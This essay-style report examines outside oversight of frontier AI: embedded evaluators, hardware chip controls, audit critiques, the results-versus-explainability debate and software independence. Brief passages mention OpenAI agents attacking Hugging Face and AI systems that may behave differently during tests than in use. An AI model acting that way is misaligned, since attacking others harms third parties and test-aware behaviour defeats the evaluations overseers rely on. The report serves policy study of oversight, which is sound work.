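1. Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company, ongoing access like an employee's. They verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished product.
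2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reports that they would start with agreements in everyone's interest, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

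Anthropic committed to the first step at once, and Amodei describes it as the key to verifying any promise about pace. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a company gains *G* if it secretly breaks the agreement and gets away with it, and loses *L* if it gets caught. If *p* is the chance of getting caught, the company does better by keeping the agreement only when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*G*, that is, when *p* is greater than *G*/(*G* + *L*). If the gain from a secret lead is four times the loss from getting caught, the chance of detection has to exceed 80 per cent. Without anyone inside the company to look, that chance might be close to zero.

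Honest companies also need the inspectors, because a company that would gladly slow down if its rivals did has no reason to do so if it suspects that they are cheating. Each company has to know that the others are complying and that the others know it is complying too. This is the common knowledge Buterin describes, applied to a handful of companies instead of the public. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) applies the same reasoning to governments, some of which may see a strategic advantage in breaking an agreement. According to Amodo (2026), in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodo cites the precedent of nuclear arms control, where verification let governments that did not trust each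 other make agreements.

What companies publish about themselves can't replace outside checking. Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, highlights Amodei's concession that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Embedded evaluators could instead check a company's claims "at the level of nuts and bolts", as Amodei is quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

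By late November Amodei wanted legislation as well, because a single company that ignored a voluntary scheme could endanger everyone. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes five principles, which Diario TI describes in some detail:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company assesses the risks whenever it begins to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, as well as before release, and it reports serious incidents.
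2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or third parties that they license, test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Regulators can block a model's release, training or internal use.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** The law makes the first step of the September plan compulsory for every frontier company.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** For the first 60 to 90 days, a company may not use a much more capable new model to develop the next one, except for safety work. A qualified agency can extend the wait.
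5. **Pacing the frontier.** Regulators stop companies from training or deploying models beyond certain levels of capability unless safety has improved to match. An agency would set the levels, and Amodei suggests no figures.

The second and fifth principles come close to the rule against deploying systems that outsiders haven't checked. They cover only frontier companies, but they also apply to models that a company has not released and may never sell. Amodei still considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

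### Anyone, or a few chosen experts

Buterin would let anyone inspect a system, while Amodei would rely mainly on selected experts. Amodei's evaluators could report to the public, but much of their evidence would stay private. According to the summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), companies would share key sensitive material with evaluators or regulators but would not necessarily publish it. Companies have good reason not to publish a frontier model's parameters and training methods, since a rival or a criminal could use them.

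The public could not check the company, and it can't check the evaluators either. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the evaluators would stay independent. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, are placed in banks by law and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator invited by the company has no such backing, may earn a fifth of what the staff at the next desk earn, and may end up applying for a job at the company. Karpf thinks the closer parallel is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed.

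Anthropic has at least partly anticipated this. Nolan reports that its evaluators can publish their findings without the company's editorial control. In June 2026 it had also proposed requiring each developer to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to that developer. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a further proposal, a system for rating and assigning evaluators so that companies can't pick a lenient one. The November principles would also give evaluators the legal backing that Karpf finds lacking. These measures make a dishonest report less likely, but an outsider still couldn't tell a thorough evaluation from a careless one without seeing some of the evidence. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also argues that OpenAI's first agreements fall short of the employee-level access it had pledged.

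The kind of checking needed depends on who has to be convinced. Two companies making an agreement need an inspector they both trust, and confidential checking can provide one. The public is far larger and more suspicious. If people are to accept a company's AI in their courts or hospitals, they have some claim to evidence that does not pass through experts the company helped to choose. The German judges reasoned similarly about voting machines.

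China's government is harder still to convince. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes a Chinese state newspaper, the Global Times, describing Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Evaluators picked by American companies are unlikely to reassure anyone who believes that.

In January 2025, Buterin outlined a different kind of check, in case making companies liable for harm was not enough. Industrial AI hardware would contain a chip that let it run only if three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, provided signatures every week. The same signatures would work for every machine, so the signatories could not switch off one country's computers and leave another's running. Random inspections could confirm that the hardware contained the chip. In an emergency,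 the scheme could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two.

Hardware inspection needs far less access to company secrets than embedded evaluators do, because inspectors would look at the hardware and not at the model. Inspectors would also learn far less, since a machine with a valid chip could be training anything. This approach treats the two sides equally, whereas Amodei wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips while asking for its cooperation. Buterin thinks that if limits are necessary, they should apply to everyone. Cryptographic proofs and public logs may eventually let outsiders confirm more without seeing any secrets, but a frontier company that wants outsiders to understand its training today has to give some of them inside access.

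### Who sets the terms

Many of Amodei's critics accept that AI needs outside checks but object to an AI company designing them. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but thinks every part of the plan happens to benefit Anthropic, which would like the law to require its rivals to do what it already does. From the right, The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) makes a similar complaint on behalf of new competitors, who can't absorb the cost of compliance as easily as a large firm. Amodei would exempt smaller companies, which partly answers this complaint, but a company about to reach the frontier would still face the full set of rules just as it became a serious rival.

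A proposal can serve its author's interests and still be right. If companies can't trust each other without inspectors, that is true even when the leading company says it. The author's interests matter more for the details, such as who licenses the evaluators, what counts as an unacceptable risk and how easily a regulator can block a model. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi supports most of the principles but worries that risk reports would be easy to game and that audits might lack enforcement power.

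Anthropic's lobbying gives critics a more specific reason for doubt. In October 2026, a draft bill that the company had shared with Congress leaked. It would have overridden much state law, and Zvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it not clearly better than passing nothing. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI, who says that this is the only federal bill Anthropic has supported and that it did none of the sensible things in Amodei's essay. Amodei has defended the company's record by pointing to decisions that cost it money, including delaying one of its models and supporting SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. The November essay also says that a federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further, which is hard to reconcile with the draft.

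Others think the plan is too weak, whoever wrote it. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI told TechCrunch that nothing in it would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI outright, and in their view even a verified slowdown would still lead towards disaster.

To settle the narrower question of whether Anthropic means what Amodei writes, Bullock has suggested that somebody draft the strong federal bill the essay describes and that Anthropic then say publicly whether it supports the bill.

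## The case for judging systems by their results

Amodei's plan and the case for refusal would both delay deployment until outsiders have checked the system. Many people think a system's results matter more than whether outsiders can check it. A patient mostly wants a diagnosis to be right, and if an opaque system gets more diagnoses right than an inspectable one, insisting on the inspectable one will harm patients. Some who argue this way would drop only the requirement that people understand how a system works. Others object to waiting for outside tests at all, which is much harder to defend.

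### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued against requiring medical AI to be explainable, citing aspirin and lithium. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. By 2019 they had used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century and still did not know why it helped.

London contrasts medicine with structural engineering. Engineers can explain why a bridge will hold because they know most of what makes bridges stand or fall. Doctors know far less about the body, so a convincing explanation is weak evidence that a treatment works. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible from women with cancer, on the theory that this made the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials disproved it. Many people also expected large doses of vitamins to prevent cancer.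 In one trial, which researchers stopped early, people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A got the disease more often than the control group, and more of them died.

London thinks doctors should choose a good result over a good explanation when they can't have both, and calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". Rudin would answer that doctors can often have both, because an interpretable model is often just as accurate.

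A well-known pneumonia case seems to count against London's argument. A neural network predicted patients' risk of death more accurately than other models did, but it rated people with asthma as being at lower risk than average. They did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the score to decide who needed intensive care could have killed some of them. Rich Caruana and colleagues, who reported the problem, preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

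London replies that the network correctly predicted who would die under the usual care. It would have been wrong only if someone had used it to predict who would die without that care. Regulators should therefore approve a system for a specific use, as they do with a drug, and only after testing it for that use. This rule is reasonable, but a trial that withheld intensive care from low-scoring patients would have exposed the problem only by harming those with asthma. With Caruana's approach, someone could have found the problem by reading the model, before anyone was hurt.

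Systems judged by their results can still be audited. London wants trials that compare a system with standard care before hospitals adopt it, and further audits as conditions change. London's position conflicts with Rudin's demand for models that people can follow, but fits well with AI Now's demand that outsiders be able to test what public agencies use.

### Human decision-makers are opaque too

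In 2018 a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British parliament, said it was unacceptable to deploy an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could fully explain its decisions. The committee accepted that this might mean delaying some uses of neural networks. John Zerilli and three colleagues objected in 2019 that no human decision-maker meets this standard.

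The reasons judges give for a decision may not be what led them to it. The research that Zerilli and colleagues review suggests that prejudicial publicity affects judges about as much as jurors, even though most people in both groups try to be impartial. Appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of which witness to believe. A loan officer may decide within seconds, based on how much they like the applicant, and then find a respectable reason. Loomis's trial judge could have sincerely believed that COMPAS made no difference to the sentence and still have been wrong.

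Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, divides this argument into two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as people are, and the second is that, if so, nobody should demand that AI be more transparent. Hill rejects the second because human minds are all opaque in much the same way and have changed little over a long time. AI systems differ widely and change fast, so their hidden processes may go wrong in ways that nobody has learned to expect. Hill's extreme example is an AI that turns the universe into paper clips because this satisfies its instructions. A more ordinary worry is that a system will discriminate in some new way that nobody thinks to look for.

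Hill is probably right about new systems. The point is weaker for a system that has made the same kind of decision for ten years without being modified, since people would by then have a good idea of how it fails. So the case for treating machines more strictly depends partly on how much experience people have with a particular machine.

Zerilli and colleagues also consider the objection that one algorithm can affect millions of people. They answer that a supreme court can too, and that how closely any decision-maker is examined, human or machine, should depend on the stakes. Their answer overlooks a difference that mattered to the German judges in the voting computer case. Loan officers have different prejudices, so an applicant whom one wrongly refuses can try another. If every lender uses the same program, the applicant gets the same wrong answer everywhere.

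Even so, the double-standard argument does not justify less auditing. For sensitive decisions such as parole and medical screening, Zerilli and colleagues want regular independent reviews of how well the decision-maker performs. If they are right, parole boards need more auditing than they get now. They also support a right to an explanation if it resembles the explanations people give, such as which factors counted most.

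### Reliability as a reason for trust

People rely on their memories without knowing how the brain stores them, because memory is usually right about ordinary things. The general view, which philosophers call reliabilism, is that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that produces mostly true beliefs, whether or not the believer understands the process. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) apply this view to computer simulations and name four sources of trust: checks of the simulation against its specification and the world, tests of whether its results hold when its assumptions change, its history of successes and failures, and the knowledge of the experts involved.

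In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the theory to machine learning and warns that a high accuracy score doesn't make a system reliable. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photographs. About 1,120 showed people with no criminal convictions, and the rest showed people convicted of or wanted for crimes. The network sorted the faces correctly about 95 per cent of the time. When the researchers assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so it had apparently found some real pattern in the photographs the first time. Durán argues that this still gives nobody a reason to believe that a person is a criminal because of their face. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and the network used no information about either.

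The score would also mislead anyone who used the network on the public. Suppose the network misclassifies 5 per cent of criminals and 5 per cent of everyone else, and that one person in a hundred is a criminal. Among 10,000 people, it would correctly flag 95 criminals and wrongly flag 495 others, so about 84 per cent of those flagged would be innocent.

A system can be reliable in one country and unreliable in another. Durán's example is Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. It did well in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its answers came close to the local doctors' best judgment. This shows that a hospital elsewhere could not simply rely on the American results, though it doesn't prove that the doctors were right.

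A system can also become less reliable over time. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, imagine a system that has correctly learned to suspect severe cancer in patients who live near a toxic factory. If the factory later closes and the extra risk disappears, the system may keep overstating how serious local patients' cancer is, and some of them may have surgery they don't need. The error would be hard to notice, because a patient who recovers after an unnecessary operation looks like a success. Véliz and colleagues think only a randomised trial, which assigns patients to different treatments by chance, can reveal this kind of error. They add that aspirin works the same way from year to year, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new data. A good record therefore supports trust in a particular version of a system when it is used on people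 like those it has already served.

Durán's theory also offers less support for secrecy than it may seem to. Its signs of reliability include how developers collected their data, which experts they consulted and whether others could replicate the results. An outsider can't judge most of these without the developer's records. A company that publishes only an excellent score leaves out much of what Durán considers grounds for trust.

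### When a worse system gives better results

People who prefer the more accurate system should compare how many errors remain after people have had a chance to fix them, but they usually compare how often each system is wrong at first. The following numbers are invented.

Suppose an opaque system and a checkable one could each make the same 100,000 decisions. The opaque system errs in 4 per cent of them, and nobody corrects those 4,000 errors. The checkable system errs in 5 per cent, or 5,000, but reviewers can find and correct some of its errors. If they correct more than 20 per cent, the checkable system does better, because fewer than 4,000 errors remain.

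The threshold depends on how much more accurate the opaque system is. If it erred in only 2 per cent of cases, reviewers would have to correct more than 60 per cent of the checkable system's errors, which few institutions could manage. It is also harsh to assume that nobody corrects the opaque system's errors, since its operator may learn of some from what happens later. If the operator corrected a tenth of the original 4,000 errors, the threshold would rise from 20 to 28 per cent.

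Other complications make the threshold harder to reach. People who are wrongly refused a benefit may appeal, but those who wrongly receive one rarely will. If 3,000 of the 5,000 errors are wrongful refusals and only those come to light, reviewers must correct more than a third of them. Reviewers will also sometimes reverse a correct decision, which cancels out one correction. Some errors can't be undone, such as diagnosing a tumour two years too late.

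In this calculation, being able to check a system helps only if somebody checks it and acts on what they find. Houston's school district, which refused to recalculate a teacher's score even after finding a mistake, would have had a *c* of zero. For an institution like that, the more accurate system is the better choice, at least if only the number of wrong decisions matters. The Houston judge thought it also mattered whether teachers could check their scores.

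### Who measured the error rate?

The example takes both error rates as given, but in practice a figure such as 4 per cent is a claim, usually made by someone who wants to sell the system. The seller may have picked easy cases, tested an older version or counted only some kinds of mistake as errors. People who want to judge systems by their results therefore need someone independent to measure those results.

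Medicine supports this reply at least as well as it supports London's argument. According to figures London cites, about half of the drugs that enter the last stage of clinical trials fail there, even though their makers have by then spent years on them and have good reason to hope. Hospitals can use drugs that nobody fully understands because regulators don't take the maker's word that they work. Without the trials, the history of aspirin and lithium would give little reason to trust a new pill, since plenty of useless remedies also had satisfied users.

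An auditor can judge a system by its results without understanding how it works. A drug trial compares people who took the drug with similar people who did not, and it can show a benefit even if every theory of how the drug works is wrong. An auditor can test software in a similar way. To tell a system with an error rate of 4 per cent from one with a rate of 5 per cent, the auditor would need to examine roughly 6,700 decisions by each, which gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent level of statistical significance. The auditor needs a fair sample and a trustworthy record of the right answers, but doesn't need to see the code.

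Judging systems by their results works well for frequent decisions whose outcomes eventually become known, such as diagnoses and loans. It works badly for rare disasters and for secret ballots, which have no later outcome to check the count against. If a system runs *n* times without failing, an auditor can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that a system fails less than once in a million uses would therefore take about three million uses without a failure. Some AI systems may also behave differently during tests, which would make test results a weaker guide to their behaviour in use.

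In such cases people need other evidence, which may have to come from inside the system or from a person who reviews each decision. The review *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* finds the case against opaque medical AI compelling when the system acts on its own, but not in general. A doctor who looks at every recommendation can catch some mistakes. But Véliz and colleagues warn that people tend to trust automated advice too much, so a hospital should measure how many mistakes its doctors catch.

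### What waiting costs

Independent tests take time, and some people object even to that delay. a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* describes effective accelerationism, or e/acc, as a movement that wants to push progress forward as fast as possible. The investor Marc Andreessen (2023) makes the best-known moral case for speed in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He holds that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that letting people die by preventing the AI that would have saved them is "a form of murder". The passage, which TechRadar quotes at more length, mentions car crashes, pandemics and soldiers killed by their own side. Andreessen also expects faster progress to create wealth. In a podcast about the essay, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) present technology as a force for growth and abundance.

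Fortune (2023) replied by asking whether anyone was seriously calling for a slowdown of AI in science and medicine, and also asked about the lives AI might end. The House of Lords committee had proposed something close to that slowdown five years earlier, including in medicine, so Andreessen was arguing against a real position. Fortune's second question is harder to answer, because if preventing a useful system makes someone responsible for the deaths that follow, so does releasing a dangerous one. We can't use Andreessen's principle to tell which mistake is worse without estimating how many deaths each would cause.

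In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom has tried to make such an estimate for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He compares humanity to a patient who will die without a risky operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. Suppose people now alive have an average of 40 years left, and a successful launch would raise this to 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, so *x* can be as high as 97 per cent. If success would add only 20 years, the limit falls to about 33 per cent.

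These figures compare launching at once with never launching. When Bostrom lets safety research reduce the risk over time, the best choice is often to wait, typically for less than ten years. He also counts only people who are already alive, leaving future generations for later work. Including them would probably favour more caution, since extinction would prevent them from ever living, while a delay would do them little harm. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls it "abhorrent" to argue for acceleration in present circumstances.

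Bostrom's model is more favourable to testing than its headline numbers suggest. In one version, nobody knows at the start how dangerous the system is, but safety tests gradually provide evidence. Launching when the tests look good works better than launching on any date fixed in advance. If the system keeps passing, people get its benefits sooner, because without the tests they would have waited longer as a precaution. The gain depends on whether those in charge will delay a system that fails.

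Another objection to waiting is that less careful developers won't wait. In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht thinks that a pause in AI development, in its most likely forms, would be a huge setback for safety. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* argues that a worldwide pause is very unlikely, so a pause would probably hold back only the countries that adopted it. This is a serious problem for a rule that stops all development in one country, but a smaller one for an audit, which delays a single system and can often begin while the developer is still working on it. Leicht's own proposals include third-party audits, according to the critical reply *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*.

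Whether an audit saves lives overall depends on how long it takes and what it is likely to find. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a medical system would save ten lives a day and that an audit delays it by 30 days. The system would have saved 300 people in that time. If the audit has a 5 per cent chance of catching a flaw that would have killed 10,000 people, it saves 500 lives on average and is worth the wait. If it takes 60 days, the delay leads to 600 deaths, more than the audit prevents on average.

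Measurements of the harm and delay caused by audit requirements would do more to settle the argument than anything Andreessen or Bostrom offers. The 170,000 deaths a day are deaths from all causes, not deaths caused by an audit requirement, and Bostrom's waiting times come from a model. To measure these effects, researchers would need to compare similar systems released with and without a required audit, and separate the days spent waiting for the auditor from the days spent fixing what the auditor found.

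## The case that audits reassure more than they reveal

An audit is worth waiting for only if it catches real flaws. Some people who worry a lot about unchecked power doubt that audits do this and suspect they mostly make everyone feel safer.

Suppose, for illustration, that half of all systems of some kind are dangerous and that every safe one passes its audit. If 80 per cent of the dangerous ones also pass, a system that has passed still has a 44 per cent chance of being dangerous. Anyone who drops other precautions because of the certificate may end up worse off than with no audit. If only 10 per cent of the dangerous systems pass, the chance falls to 9 per cent, and the certificate is very useful. Critics think real audits are closer to the first case, but for different reasons, and some of the problems they identify are much easier to fix than others.

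### Checking the paperwork

The accounting scholar Michael Power made the best-known version of the complaint in *The Audit Society* (Power, 1999; first published 1997). He traces the growth of auditing to political demands for accountability and control, and argues that people expect more from audits than audits can deliver.

An auditor can't watch every operation in a hospital or every lesson in a school, so they examine the organisation's internal controls (the procedures it uses to supervise itself) and the records those controls produce. The organisation learns which records auditors want and arranges its work to produce them. Each step is sensible, but the auditor may end up confirming that a hospital files its complaints properly without learning whether its surgeons are any good. An AI company could likewise show a signed review form for every release, even if its tests would never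 have found a problem.

Power criticises a way of auditing that people could change. In a later article, *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, Power accepts that auditing can add value and need not undermine an organisation's purpose. Defenders can also point to audits that examine the evidence directly, such as a hand count of ballots. Amodei's embedded evaluators could expose a false form, but they would also have to judge the practices themselves, because perfect compliance with inadequate practices is worth little.

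Checking an AI system's behaviour, and not just its paperwork, is expensive. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated what they had done. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them enormous, and a message board in 1.2 million fragments. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, report that METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI to read it all, and still worried about whether the AI was describing the agents' behaviour truthfully. They nevertheless call the public report remarkably thorough. So outsiders can examine what an AI system did, at least after a disaster, but they may have to rely on another system that they can't fully check.

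### Accountability and trust

The philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks the wrong kind of accountability can make things worse. *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (O'Neill, 2002), from her BBC lectures, describes British public services that had to meet targets, keep detailed records and compete in league tables. In theory this made them answerable to the public, but in practice they answered to regulators, ministries and funders, who picked indicators that were easy to measure. Schools then had a reason to choose the exam board with the easiest papers. Hospitals could shorten their waiting lists fastest by concentrating on certain procedures, even if other patients needed treatment more. The police had to prepare cases so elaborately that they brought fewer criminals to court.

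O'Neill also doubts that publishing more information makes people more honest. A head teacher who knows that a reference will become public may write a bland one. Deception destroys trust, but secrecy often involves no deception, as when a doctor keeps a patient's records confidential.

O'Neill adds that if the new accountability worked, trust should have revived, but people reported more mistrust. This is the weakest part of the argument. The two trends may be unrelated, and O'Neill says in the same lectures that polls are a poor guide to trust, since people who claim to distrust hospitals still want their operations. The argument about incentives is much better and doesn't depend on the polls.

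A former inspector defended the culture of accountability in a reply on BBC Radio 4's *Taking Issue* (2002). Defenders can also cite O'Neill's concession that nobody knows how much misconduct went undetected in the past. Harold Shipman, a family doctor convicted in 2000 of murdering 15 patients, had the trust of many of the people he killed.

O'Neill would also keep accountability. She would have professionals explain their work to independent judges with enough time and experience to assess the evidence, and would give the public information it can check. Embedded evaluators are meant to play much the same role as these judges. When experts use their own judgment, however, their findings are harder to compare. An agency could reduce that problem by setting the question in advance and letting the expert choose the method.

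### Seeing a fault without being able to fix it

In *Seeing without knowing*, Mike Ananny and AI Now co-founder Kate Crawford (2018) object to the assumption that whoever can see into a system can govern it, and list ten limits to transparency. The most important for audits is that exposure changes nothing unless the people exposed fear the consequences or somebody can force them to act. Companies that trade in personal data, for example, have survived a great deal of criticism. If bad conduct continues after everyone knows about it, the public may become more cynical.

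Access doesn't guarantee understanding either. When Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas, engineers with complete access to the software couldn't pinpoint the fault. Ananny and Crawford would rather examine the whole arrangement around a system, including the institutions that use it and the people it affects.

The Houston school district's refusal to correct known mistakes fits Ananny and Crawford's argument. But Houston is also a counterexample, because what the teachers learned about the scores helped them in court. Disclosure had an effect there because a judge could rule against the district. The criticism therefore applies to disclosure without enforcement, and a defender of audits can accept it and ask for a regulator with power to act. If nobody understands a system well enough, Ananny and Crawford go further and suggest asking whether anyone should build it at all.

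### Auditors who compete for clients

Several proposals for governing AI rely on private auditors. Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom wants the government to set safety standards and license "independent verification organizations" to check whether developers meet them. Developers that volunteer to be checked would get some protection from lawsuits, and auditors that fail to uphold the standards could lose their licences. California adopted part of this idea in September 2026, with one law on standards for such organisations and another creating a registry of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

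In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy researcher Keller Scholl argues that an auditor that demands more than the legal minimum will be slower and more expensive than its rivals, so developers will go elsewhere. Credit rating agencies gave in to the same pressure before the 2008 crash. Penalties are often too small to deter leniency. The accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of $745,000. If leniency kept a hypothetical client worth $1 million a year, the auditor would come out ahead even if a fine of that size were certain.

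Customers may not push for strict audits. Someone buying a building wants a strict fire inspection because their own building could burn. But a company buying AI may prefer a developer with a lenient auditor, since that developer can concentrate on features while strangers bear much of the risk.

The obvious remedy is to assign auditors at random, but Scholl argues that this would remove the competition that was supposed to make auditors invent better tests. That is a serious problem for Fathom's plan but probably not a fatal one. Under Anthropic's proposal to rate evaluators as well as assign them, an agency could send more work to the better ones, who would then compete to satisfy the agency instead of the developer. An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, suggests that changing who assigns and pays auditors makes them more truthful. The agency would still need to tell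 which auditors are good, which is difficult when the disasters that audits are supposed to prevent are rare.

Another option is to use government assessors instead of a market for private audits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that there are only about five frontier companies, and that government assessors could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from nothing. Scholl's argument gives no reason to reject this option.

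### When the company is unwilling

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, wants independent audits of the risk reports that AI companies publish, and credits existing reports with revealing things that embarrassed the companies. But those companies were at least trying to be informative, and he worries about gaming by companies that are not. Anthropic has two safety frameworks, its own policy and one written to comply with California's SB 53. Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms Mowshowitz reproduces, says the second is weaker and has no binding rules for models the company uses internally.

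Tests before release have a similar weakness. The major companies already let outsiders test their models, but a bad result need not stop a release. The Institute for Security and Technology found this gap in a proposed federal framework. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI testing, would have to evaluate each frontier model but could not block its release. If CAISI missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so the requirement would have little effect unless CAISI had enough staff to keep up.

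These are faults in the rules, and better rules could fix many of them. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would require regular risk reports, and The Decoder says the framework includes fines for false statements, whistleblower protections and a power to block risky models. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they obeyed every rule, and Mowshowitz agrees.

Such powers only help if the regulator can recognise a bad report. A fine for lying won't deter a company from writing a report that is true but leaves out what matters. Auditors would need to see the underlying evidence, which a company may resist sharing. The Hindustan Times editorial *Companies need to prove their safety measures work* reports that OpenAI's outside investigators struggled to get the full data on the Hugging Face attack and could not question the model involved. It calls for access that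 a company cannot withdraw.

### Those who would stop

For some critics, no improvement in audits would be enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superintelligence would inevitably lead to doom, as the Hindustan Times reports in *Making AI safer is not impossible*. If they are right, nobody knows how to build a superintelligence that deserves to pass an audit, so auditors have no sensible standard to apply and a certificate would only remove a reason to stop.

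Recent experience gives this view some support. AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, according to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*. Testing can also go wrong. Britain's AI Security Institute, which exists partly to prevent AI cyberattacks, accidentally launched one while testing a frontier model, according to the Hindustan Times article. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, shares outsiders' fear of AI and puts the chance that it kills everyone within a decade at more than one in ten.

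Amodei replies that the size of the risk depends on developers' choices. The Indian Express quotes him calling today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and he thinks an extra year or two of study before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He also promises to stop if Anthropic can no longer build AI safely, but Zvi finds no explanation of how Amodei would know when that happens. According to Calvin's list, the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy drops the company's commitment to slow or stop on its own when it can't give enough assurance about the risks.

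If stronger systems fail in the same ways as weaker ones, auditors can learn from small failures and improve their tests in time. But if stronger systems fail in new ways, years of clean audits are poor evidence of safety, and the first serious failure may leave no one alive to revise the tests. Neither side can yet show which is true, and this uncertainty is a better reason to delay deployment than to trust an audit certificate.

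Unlike the other criticisms, this one rules out using any audit to justify building superintelligence. But a ban would also need audits, because someone would have to confirm that no company or government was secretly training a forbidden model. That claim is easier to check, because inspectors could rely largely on examining hardware, as in Buterin's chip scheme.

### What a working audit would look like

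A high pass rate could mean that the systems are good or that the audits are weak. One way to find out is to plant faults in some of the systems without telling the auditors which ones. If the auditors miss 16 of 20 planted faults, a critic has good reason to ignore their certificates. Catching 18 would be encouraging, although real faults may be harder to find than planted ones.

If audits were working, a critic should also expect to see several things in the ordinary record:

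- Auditors report problems that the company's own reports left out.
- Some companies delay or change a product because of what an auditor found.
- Auditors who deliver bad news keep getting work.
- Systems with clean audits cause fewer serious incidents than similar systems without them.

The public also needs to know when an auditor and a company disagree. Financial Express' *Question mark over AI giants’ audits* proposes letting companies correct errors and point out dangerous details, while an independent reviewer decides what to withhold. The published version would still include the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for any cuts and a note of any serious disagreement.

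A little evidence of this kind already exists. According to Zvi, METR has questioned the method behind an AI company's risk report while agreeing that the risk was low. A sceptic would learn more from a case where the evaluator thought the risk was high and the company wanted to release the model anyway.

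## Whether a check can be built into the system

The public still has to trust even an independent evaluator. Designers can sometimes reduce that need by building systems whose errors leave evidence that outsiders can find for themselves. Election specialists have taken this idea furthest, and engineers are now trying versions of it on ordinary software and AI models.

### Software independence

Rivest and Wack (2006), of MIT and the US standards institute NIST, gave the idea its usual name, software independence. A voting system is software-independent if an undetected error in its software can't cause an undetectable change in the result. The software can have many bugs, as long as something other than the software can reveal it if a bug changes who wins.

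Rivest (2008), in *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems*, suggests testing a design by imagining an attacker who has the source code and can secretly replace any of the software. If the attacker could change the winner without fear of detection, the system depends on its software. Sarasota's paperless machines fail this test, while a scanner that counts paper ballots passes because people can count the same ballots by hand. The test also covers ordinary programming mistakes, which can do the same damage as an attacker.

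Rivest calls a system strongly software-independent if officials can also correct the outcome without rerunning the election, as they did in Northampton County. Cryptography can serve the same purpose as paper records. In some cryptographic voting systems, voters take home a receipt that lets them confirm that the system recorded their vote but doesn't reveal how they voted.

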